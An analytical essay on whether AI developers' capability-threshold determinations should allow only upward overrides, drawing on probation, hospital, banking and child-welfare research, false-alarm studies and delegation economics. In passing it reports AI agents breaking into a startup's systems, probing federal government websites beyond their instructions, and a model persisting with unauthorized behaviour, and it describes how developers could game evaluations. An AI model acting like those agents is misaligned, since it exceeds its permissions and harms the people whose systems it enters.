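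A larger study gives a similar result. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people in the same federal system, over a period that includes the earlier sample, with arrests tracked for two years. Officers overrode 10.6% of the scores, and about 99% of the overrides raised the risk level. The study measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later arrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5. Among people whose scores officers overrode, the AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the adjusted ones.

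The loss depended on the kind of override. Judicial policy required officers to place people convicted of sex offenses in the highest risk level at first, then lower the level for those whom a thorough review showed to be less dangerous. For these overrides, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. When officers had to justify an override individually, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. The larger drop is partly arithmetic, because risk levels cannot rank people if nearly all of them have the same level. An upward-only rule has the same effect when it marks every new AI model as "crossed".

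Few of the individual reasons resembled a broken leg. More than half concerned things the score already measured, such as drug use or criminal history, so officers were counting them twice. Others concerned workload, since a person with an electronic monitor, for example, takes up more of an officer's time whatever the risk of a new crime. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) analyzed 15,744 people in Quebec and found that overrides were rare and occurred under a few combinations of circumstances. If the same circumstances keep leading to overrides, researchers can add them to the formula and test whether they predict anything.

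Studies of other risk scores mostly agree. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that overrides in Canada reduced accuracy, particularly for people convicted of sex offenses, whose risk levels officers raised too much. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found similar results with an Ontario version of the score. The table adds two studies that Cohen and colleagues summarize, one by McCafferty (2015) on young people in Ohio and one by Guay and Parent (2018) on adults in Canada.

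| Study | People | Share overridden | Share of overrides that went up | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues, 2012 | 26,150 | 16.5% | 90% | Lower |
| McCafferty, 2015 | 11,008 | 7% | Not given in the summary | Lower, but not significantly |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2016 | 58,524 | 9.4% | 98% | Lower |
| Guay and Parent, 2018 | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Lower |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2020 | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Lower |
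| Orton and colleagues, 2021 | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally lower |

Guay and Parent's result is evidence against concluding from most of these rows that upgrades are bad and downgrades are good, because most of the overrides they studied lowered the risk level and accuracy still fell. The federal data from 2016 are slightly more favorable to downgrades. Officers moved 82 people down by one level from "moderate" or "low/moderate", and the police arrested six of them within a year. There would have been about 11 arrests at the rates for their original levels and about five at the rates for their new levels. These downgrades look well judged, but if the original levels had been right, there would still have been about a 7% chance of six or fewer arrests.

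Officers probably tend to raise risk scores because people will blame them if someone they rated as low-risk commits a terrible crime, and few will notice if they supervise a harmless person too closely. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers wanted to err on the side of caution with sex offenders. A one-sided rule to correct this bias would limit upgrades. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, since a finding of "crossed" can bring outside review, extra safeguards or delay. The probation studies are therefore weak evidence about which direction a developer should restrict, but they show that experts can override scores in the cautious direction thousands of times and add almost no information.

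Another limitation of the studies is that their main results, which measure how well a risk level ranks people, treat an arrest for a minor crime the same as an arrest for a serious one. An officer who raises someone's risk level because a sexual assault, though rare, would be much worse than a theft may be making a defensible choice about how to weigh harms. But then the officer should supervise that person more closely without changing the estimate of risk, for the reason Jeffrey gave about the polio vaccine.

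Cohen and colleagues stop short of recommending a ban on overrides. Officers who lost the power to override might ignore the official level and supervise people as they saw fit, or adjust the answers that go into the score until it gave the level they wanted. A developer's experts could likewise adjust the scoring of their tests if a rule forbade downgrades.

### A hospital rule and a banking rule

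Some institutions treat raising the level of concern above a score differently from lowering it. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, and the Royal College of Physicians published the current version, NEWS2, in 2017. Nurses record six measurements, such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate, and each adds points if it is abnormal. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review by a clinician, and 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. The College says that a professional's concern about a patient should override the score if the professional considers it necessary to escalate care. It does not similarly permit professionals to ignore a high score because the patient looks fine.

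That resembles an upward-only rule, but only for the decision to call for help. The team that arrives examines the patient and may conclude that nothing more is needed, so judgment can lower the level of care once someone with more expertise has seen the patient. A mistaken call usually takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time, though too many can make staff slow to respond. An AI determination under an upward-only rule has no such second stage, because the developer must keep the finding of "crossed" whatever a closer review finds.

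NEWS2 also has a way to correct scores that are misleadingly high. Some people with chronic lung disease have low blood oxygen even when they are stable, so the ordinary scale would keep setting off alarms. A qualified clinician can put such a patient on a second oxygen scale with a lower target range, and must record the decision in the notes. This is in effect a downgrade, but the clinician makes it for a specific medical reason and before the next alarm.

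Some evidence suggests that staff concern adds information to such scores. In a Dutch study of surgical wards, Douw and colleagues (2016) found that an early-warning score combined with the signs that worried nurses predicted deterioration better than the score alone. Nurses can see that a patient is restless or looks pale, which the score leaves out. The federal probation officers, by contrast, were often reacting to facts already in the score.

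Banks are more like AI developers because they also benefit from a favorable result. Large banks in the European Union may use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and a lower estimate usually lets the bank hold less capital against the loan. Staff can override the model, for instance if they know that a company has just lost its main customer. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and the Treatment of Defaulted Exposures* (2017), banks should limit how far an override can lower the model's estimate, but should not limit how far it can raise it.

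So the Authority restricts favorable overrides but doesn't forbid them. Banks have an obvious motive to misuse them, but the Authority can still allow them because other rules help expose misuse. EU law requires banks to document each override and the person responsible, and to analyze how the overridden loans performed, including the results for each person. A bank can therefore check, as Meehl proposed, whether one manager's upgraded borrowers default unusually often. The guidelines also tell banks to improve a model if staff override it too often, since frequent overrides suggest that the model is leaving something out.

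### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that people can usefully override scores in both directions comes from a software error at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each case from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's earlier contact with public services. The tool labeled some high-scoring cases as mandatory investigations, but a worker could still decline one with a supervisor's approval.

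The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so workers had seen the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low but to only 15% of the other families in that range.

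There is weaker evidence for downward corrections. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They dropped the other 43% with a supervisor's approval. A strict ban on downgrades would have forced them to investigate all the mislabeled cases. Below the highest scores, however, workers showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high.

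Several conditions helped the workers. They had heard the call, could check the original records, which were correct, and had done the job for years without a score. They also investigated about 45% of cases before and after they had the tool, probably because the county lacked the staff to do more. Each unnecessary investigation took time that another family might have needed, so workers had a reason to take false alarms seriously. Without a limit on the number of investigations, the cautious choice would have been to investigate everyone.

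In the study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a child's risk. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in most of the cases that workers dropped, so the evidence that they were right to drop them is indirect.

Experts in other settings may be better at correcting scores that are too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained mistakes. For violent offenses, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but follow ones that were mistakenly lenient, the reverse of what the call workers did. Experts are not always more reliable in the cautious direction, so a developer would need to check its own experts.

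### What carries over to AI determinations

The main obstacle to such a check is the small number of cases. The federal probation studies could show that upgrades added nothing because they included thousands of upgrades, while a developer makes only a handful of determinations a year. If a developer's experts made five findings of "not crossed" and all five turned out to be right, their true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need 59 correct findings in a row to bring that limit below 5%.

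A developer also rarely learns whether a finding was right, whereas police records show whether someone was arrested and a bank knows which loans have defaulted. Bank regulators can tolerate favorable overrides because defaults would expose a bad judgment. A developer has the same incentive as a bank to find in its own favor, but lacks a comparable record. This is a good reason to restrict downgrades more tightly than European regulators restrict favorable overrides by banks.

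Formulas do well against clinicians partly because researchers choose items related to known outcomes and then check the predictions on new cases. But nobody has fitted an AI benchmark to a set of models known to have crossed a threshold. The 0.6 cutoff on Anthropic's research test suite was itself a judgment call, so Grove's meta-analysis gives little reason to favor it over the judgment of an expert who overrules it.

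Benchmarks also go out of date much faster than other scores. The federal probation service used the same 15 items throughout the five years that Cohen and colleagues studied, and those items still separated high-risk from low-risk people at the end. Anthropic's automated research tests went from informative to mostly saturated within a few model releases. Once every model passes a test, the score leaves out almost everything that matters, so experts have to judge every case from scratch instead of correcting for a rare exception like a broken leg.

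Like the call workers and nurses, though, a developer's experts can observe things that the score omits, such as a model repeating a failed experiment. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. On that view, a developer should ask staff what they have seen the model do, as well as whether they think it has crossed the threshold.

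A company could also ask its experts for predictions that someone can check. Anthropic came close in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6 when it asked what three months of work on tools could achieve. If a team had attempted that work, the company would have had an outcome by May to compare with the answers.

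## What repeated false alarms cost

Because the tests were saturated and the default was cautious, an upward-only rule would have produced a finding of "crossed" in every Anthropic determination on AI research since late 2025. At least the first two would probably have been false alarms. Repeated false alarms trigger unnecessary measures and make the finding uninformative. They may also teach people to ignore later findings, and they give the developer a reason to weaken the policy.

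### Unneeded safeguards and delays

The direct burden of a false alarm depends on what a finding of "crossed" triggers. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, much of the burden was staff time. Karnofsky (2026), writing from inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that engineers had to build filters into the production systems and keep them running cheaply. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked, ruled on exemptions, and worked with partners who offered the models on other platforms. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and worries that the accompanying security measures drew attention away from many small, routine improvements. A false alarm can therefore reduce safety as well as waste money, if the people who respond to it would otherwise have been reducing a bigger risk.

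Delays can be a much greater burden. The pauses of August to December 2026 show the possible scale, although none was a false alarm. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It expanded its safety testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to an earlier incident in which OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the startup Hugging Face.

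OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in late September, and the pause lasted until October 1 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Around the same time, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but, in the company's words, "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

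Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

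The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A six-week delay can still matter a lot for a company's position, even if it hardly affects the long-run pace of the field.

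If a mistaken finding had triggered the same delay, the public would therefore have lost little. But when the finding is correct, such a delay provides only a few extra days, plus whatever the company achieves on security and alignment in that time. The fact that false alarms do little harm is a good argument for a cautious rule only if the response is worthwhile when the alarm is real.

Repeated false alarms add to the delay, though less than one might expect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Suppose every new model received a finding of "crossed" and each finding triggered such a wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that 60-day waits would postpone superintelligence by about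 four months in total, and 14-day waits by 37 days. The delay is this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly inadequate and thinks AI companies should stop altogether.

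Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and poverty reduction, which a general delay would postpone. A long halt by one company may also make AI less safe. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, but a false alarm that gave the lead to a less careful company could do more harm than the miss it was meant to prevent.

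A natural way to limit the harm from false alarms is to respond to uncertain findings with small, reversible measures. A company can remove a filter, and an unnecessary outside review takes some staff time. Security spending is harder to recover, though it usually helps protect later models too, and months of lost development cannot be recovered at all.

### A finding that never changes

Between 2002 and 2011, the United States government published a color-coded terrorist threat level. The scale had five levels, and the national level never fell below the third, yellow. The separate level for air travel stayed at the fourth, orange, from August 2006 until the government scrapped the system. A traveler who saw an orange sign at an airport in 2009 therefore learned almost nothing about the threat that day.

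A finding of "crossed" carries no information if the rule always yields it. In the worked example with functioning tests, the probability that a model had crossed the threshold rose from 10% to 31% after a finding of "crossed" under an upward-only rule. Once every model passes the tests and the default is cautious, the same finding leaves the probability at 10%, and other companies and governments would have no reason to act on it.

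Anthropic has described a related problem. When it first wrote its policy in 2023, it planned to apply safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold, and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. In February 2026, it wrote that this wider action had mostly not happened. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty weakened the case for others to act.

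Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. Karnofsky adds that more than nine months after Anthropic activated the protections for Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

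Caution was only partly to blame for this. Anthropic lacked strong evidence, and a finding of "not crossed" would not have given it any. But adding safeguards as a precaution meant that they could no longer signal a confirmed danger. If later experiments had shown that a model really could help a novice build a weapon, the public would have seen no new safeguards, because they were already in place.

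OpenAI gave outsiders more information about Astra by distinguishing a suspicion that the model met the Critical level from a finding that it did. Outsiders therefore learned something new when the company confirmed it. An upward-only rule could preserve this distinction if the developer published its probability estimate, or at least its reasons, with the determination. Readers who looked beyond the label would then get most of the information, though an uncertain developer would be no more persuasive.

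### Do people stop responding?

After enough false alarms, people may stop reacting to real ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and they disagree about how strong it is.

Researchers have studied tornado warnings closely, since about three quarters of the warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. The effect was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid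 false alarms.

That study measured casualties, not how people reacted to warnings. Surveys about those reactions have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no such relationship. Their respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their beliefs about false alarms did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. This may explain the finding, because people are unlikely to lose trust in warnings over false alarms they don't notice.

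A costly false alarm does not always make people ignore the next warning. In 1996, South Carolina ordered coastal residents to evacuate for two hurricanes within two months, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second hurricane.

Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive care beds for a month. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that the nurses responded more slowly to alarms when they had heard more unnecessary ones in the previous two hours. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January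 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths, though alarm fatigue was only one of the causes.

High false alarm rates don't have this effect on every profession. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied alerts that warn air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centers with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can judge the danger themselves from the aircraft on their screens, whereas a nurse often has to walk to another room to check on a patient.

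A developer makes only a handful of determinations a year, much closer to the frequency of hurricane evacuations than of hospital alarms, so its own staff are unlikely to develop alarm fatigue. The risk is greater with outsiders, who cannot check the evidence and may have reasons to disbelieve it. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic slowed down alone on uncertain evidence, most people would see it as "crying wolf", while rival developers would take advantage. A town knows by evening whether a tornado came, but nobody may ever establish whether an AI alarm was false. If a developer declares a model dangerous and no disaster follows, skeptics will assume the danger never existed, even though the safeguards may have worked.

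There is little direct evidence about how governments respond to repeated AI alarms. Condon reports that in September, days after agreeing with China's president to share information about AI dangers, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His statement followed real incidents, so it is not evidence about the effect of false alarms. It does suggest that some audiences have other reasons to ignore a warning, and a developer's false alarms would not change the response of audiences who would have ignored it anyway.

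In a laboratory experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and a recommendation. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether participants followed the recommendation, but adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. Publishing a probability may therefore be a partial remedy for AI developers, and may do more to keep people heeding their warnings than making those warnings slightly more accurate.

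False alarms can also serve as drills. Lifland lists this as one advantage of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which lets the company practice a technique it may later need to use for longer. Steps that prove unnecessary can still reveal slow approvals, missing tools or customers who need exemptions. The practice is most useful the first time, and it helps only if the company would use the same procedure again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. An improvised pause gives less practice than a planned one, and a company can hold a planned drill without first declaring that a model is dangerous.

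### Pressure to change the policy

A developer that repeatedly has to take expensive measures it considers unnecessary may change its policy. An upward-only rule makes this more likely, because experts who believe a model has not crossed the capability threshold cannot lower the determination.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, looks at first like an example. Under earlier versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level, and Anthropic was supposed to hold the model back until they were ready. Version 3.0 still describes capability thresholds, but it presents the strictest protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans less demanding measures for itself and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

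Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for acting on a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

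The account given by Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, fits the idea of pressure more closely. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities that would cross the higher thresholds, for novel weapons or for AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of them, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which by his account could have been extremely damaging to the company with little benefit to the public. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, however.

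But repeated false alarms did not lead to the rewrite. Karnofsky started pushing for it in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first activated its stronger protections. The company described the cost of those protections as reasonable and kept them in the new policy. It relaxed the consequences of crossing thresholds that no model had yet reached, but that its leaders thought models might well reach within two years. One expected finding with drastic consequences was enough to prompt the change, so a rule that produced many findings with mild consequences might be easier to sustain.

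Some smaller changes also fit the account only loosely. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, having concluded that the ability, at the level it had defined, did not require them. In May 2025, eight days before it activated the stronger protections, it narrowed their security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. The timing looks suspicious, though a company also has good reason to reread a requirement just before it takes effect. Later, Anthropic said that near-future models could well cross the threshold of doing an entry-level researcher's job, and two weeks after that, Version 3.0 no longer listed the threshold. The burden of compliance does not explain that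 change, because Anthropic had already done most of what a crossing would have required.

Critics saw version 3.0 as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had compared the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The same commenter had argued for years that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. In this view, a company has not committed to pausing if it can revise the policy whenever it disagrees with the result.

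Karnofsky replies that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that people should ask whether a change is good instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonorable. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Whatever the merits of the new policy, the critics are right that Anthropic weakened a commitment, since a general requirement to delay now applies only in certain competitive situations. Their argument also applies to an upward-only rule. If the developer can rewrite its own policy, the rule will prevent self-serving findings only for as long as the company is willing to accept the burden of following it.

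Softer consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to be candid. Karnofsky predicted that the company could be more honest about risk once its conclusions had less extreme consequences for it. In November 2026 Anthropic found that it had met its threshold for AI research, and the new policy did not require it to stop. By Karnofsky's account, a similar finding under the old policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. This is only one case, and METR had published its own assessment five days earlier, so the softer policy may not have been decisive.

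OpenAI's experience shows that a company will sometimes follow its safety policy even when doing so delays its work. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly, on its own, because of such a policy. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to have the right safeguards first. The delay lasted only several weeks, so Karnofsky might not count it as significant, but OpenAI accepted it before knowing whether the alarm was correct.

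### Early alarms as errors of timing

When a capability is improving quickly, it may be better to think of a false alarm as a finding that came too early than as an error about one model. If a model falls just short of a threshold and its successor crosses it three months later, a developer that declared the threshold crossed for the first model has paid for three months of unneeded safeguards. A run of false alarms before a real crossing is then one early alarm, and its direct costs overlap because the developer does not have to build the same security again for every model.

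The developer can decide when to raise the alarm by weighing the two kinds of error month by month, just as it would for a single model. If a month of missing safeguards is 19 times as bad as a month of unneeded ones, it should declare "crossed" once the probability that models have already crossed the threshold reaches 5%.

When a developer acts at a 5% chance that models have crossed the threshold, the expected time under unneeded safeguards depends on how fast the capability is developing. Suppose experts think models are equally likely to cross at any time in the next 20 months. The developer should declare "crossed" after one month and expect about nine months of unneeded safeguards. If the experts expected the crossing within four months, the developer should act after six days and expect only about 1.8 months of unneeded safeguards, although the alarm has the same 95% chance of being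 false when raised.

Faster progress therefore makes early alarms less harmful. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic says the length of task AI models can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months when measured in March 2025. If models had to handle tasks four times as long to cross a threshold, an alarm today would be 14 months early at the older pace and eight months early at the newer one.

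Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how early false alarms might come. An upward-only rule would have required a finding of "crossed" for Claude Opus 4.5, almost a year before the company reached that finding and about eight months before the date on which METR thought a crossing was plausible. The comparison is loose because Anthropic changed the threshold in between. The harm would have depended on what the finding triggered. If it had triggered only an outside review of each Risk Report, the mistake would have led to two to four unnecessary reviews. If it had stopped development, the eight-month delay would have been longer than the usual gap between American companies and, by Amodei's estimate, could have used up the whole American lead over China.

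The argument also works better for some thresholds than for others. Anthropic's threshold for AI research now concerns the pace of the whole company, which can cross it later with better models. But a filter covers a particular model. If Opus 4 could never have helped a novice build a weapon, its filter was unnecessary for as long as people used it, even though Anthropic found in 2026 that a successor, Claude Mythos 5, had crossed the corresponding threshold. Activating the filter early still gave Anthropic a year to improve its filters before it was confident that it needed them.

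All of this assumes that AI will eventually cross the threshold. Progress on the capability may stall, or the threshold may require an ability that better scores do not bring, such as the judgment to choose a research direction. The alarm then stays false, and a developer that cannot downgrade has to keep meeting the requirements it triggered.

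## Rules that limit downgrades without banning them

A developer could let its experts lower a determination under certain conditions, so that they can correct a false alarm. The best reason to make those conditions strict is that the experts work for a company that usually gains from a finding of "not crossed", which may spare it an outside review, a delay or an expensive security program. Even honest experts can favor that finding when a result is ambiguous, because it lets their colleagues continue their work.

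### Delegating to a biased expert

Economists have a standard model of this situation, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. A principal, such as a company's board, lets an agent decide because the agent knows more, but the agent wants a somewhat different decision. The principal cannot pay the agent to be honest, so she can only limit the decisions from which the agent may choose.

Suppose a model's true capability level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the expert can observe it. The board wants a verdict equal to the true level, while the expert wants one that is lower by *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual verdict and the preferred one. If *b* is 0.2 and the board sets no limit, a model with a true level of 0.7 gets a verdict of 0.5.

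The board's best rule is to set a floor, *f*, and let the expert choose any level at or above it. The expert picks *f* whenever the true level is below *f* + *b*, so the models rated *f* have true levels from 0 to *f* + *b*, with an average of (*f* + *b*)/2. The board loses least when *f* equals this average, so *f* = (*f* + *b*)/2, which gives *f* = *b*.

With a bias of 0.2, the floor is therefore 0.2, and it determines the verdict in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the expert still chooses a verdict that is 0.2 too low. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the expert would pick the floor whatever the true level, so every verdict is 0.5, the board's best guess without any expert.

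The floor helps only modestly. At a bias of 0.2, it lowers the board's average loss to about 0.029, from 0.035 when the expert may choose any verdict from 0 to 1. If the board ignores the expert and always uses 0.5, its loss is 0.083, so a moderately biased expert is still much better than no expert.

In these figures, a verdict that is too low counts as just as bad as one that is too high by the same amount. If it is *w* times as bad, the same kind of calculation gives a best floor of *b*√*w*, where *b* is the bias. For *w* = 19, a bias of 0.1 gives a floor of about 0.44, which leaves the expert some freedom above it, while a bias of 0.2 leaves none. High stakes can therefore justify removing all discretion, but only if the bias is also fairly large.

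An actual determination is either "crossed" or "not crossed", so a board cannot reduce the bias with a floor and has to either allow "not crossed" or forbid it. Suppose the board wants a finding of "crossed" whenever the probability of crossing is above 5%, and the experts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An expert who clears every model below 10% then does as much damage as a ban on clearing models. An expert who clears every model below 8% does less, and one who clears every model below 15% does four times as much as the ban. When misses are very bad, a bias of a few percentage points can make a ban better. The ban looks worse if most models are well below 5%, because it then produces many more false alarms.

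More general versions of the model support limits short of a ban. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that when the two sides' preferences are close enough, the best rule is a continuous range of permitted decisions. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) finds that for small biases a single limit is best under almost all common assumptions about the true state, and that giving a biased agent complete freedom is never best. It compares such a limit to companies letting division managers approve investments up to a certain size and refer larger ones to their superiors.

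The basic model assumes that the expert already knows the answer. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studies an agent who has to work to find out, and who has little reason to do so without any influence on the decision. Under a flat ban on downgrades, experts would likewise gain little from spending weeks documenting what a model cannot do. Ball and Gao find that if the bias is small, the principal should also forbid a range of decisions around the one an uninformed agent would choose. The agent then has a reason to investigate, because it can no longer choose the decision it would prefer when uninformed. A developer could do something similar by refusing to accept "probably not crossed" on weak evidence while accepting a well-supported finding that the model is far below the threshold.

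In these models, the principal wants the right answer and can enforce the limit, but a developer may have nobody in that position. Anthropic's two decision-makers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, have the same interest in the company's success as the experts who advise them. A limit on the experts alone would not address the decision-makers' own bias.

### When the bias runs upward

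If the expert instead prefers a verdict that is too high by *b*, the best rule is a cap at 1 − *b* (0.8 for a bias of 0.2), with free choice below it. An upward-only rule would restrict the expert in the wrong direction.

Several people involved in a determination may have reasons to overstate a capability. A company that says AI is greatly accelerating its research is also telling customers and investors that its product is powerful. Anthropic discussed its threshold for AI research in filings for its stock market listing. Employees who joined because they worry about AI may think a false alarm is worth the attention it brings. An outside evaluator may find it easier to raise money when models look dangerous. Even without a motive, people can overrate a tool they use every day, as METR found in its trial with experienced programmers.

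These motives probably matter more for AI research than for biological weapons, because help with a weapon would attract few customers. For most thresholds, the consequences of a "crossed" finding still give a company more reason to lean toward "not crossed". But the size of the bias is unknown, and its direction could differ between the company's leaders, staff and reviewers. A developer that sets a very high bar for downgrades should therefore set some bar for upgrades too.

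### How a developer can get around the limit

A developer that wants a model cleared can influence every step of a determination before the final override, most simply by choosing a favorable version of a test. Suppose there are five defensible versions, and each has an independent 80% chance of flagging a model that has crossed the capability threshold. If the developer can choose which version to report, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one that clears the model. The procedure's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 33% without any downgrade. Real versions would tend to agree with one another, so the actual drop would be smaller.

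Weak elicitation has a similar effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, includes an invented example. A model scores 47% under standard conditions and 64% with extra scaffolding, more time and the best of five attempts. A developer with a threshold between those scores could get either result by choosing the test conditions. Testing a model only with its safeguards on can also make it look less capable than it would be after someone bypassed them.

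Surveys are just as easy to bias. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 used an answer scale that hid small probabilities, and that the company afterward questioned only the people who gave worrying answers. An upward-only rule would not have prohibited either practice.

The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition for AI research in April and July 2026, and its definition for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. It gave reasons for each change, and its board has to approve changes to the policy. But the two officials who make the determinations also propose those changes, and the Responsible Scaling Officer uses judgment to interpret the existing text.

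Finally, a developer may never fully analyze a model's risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report to cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Anthropic must therefore judge how dangerous such a model is before the policy requires a full analysis of it. A low estimate at this stage has much the same effect as a downgrade, and outsiders may not learn that the model exists.

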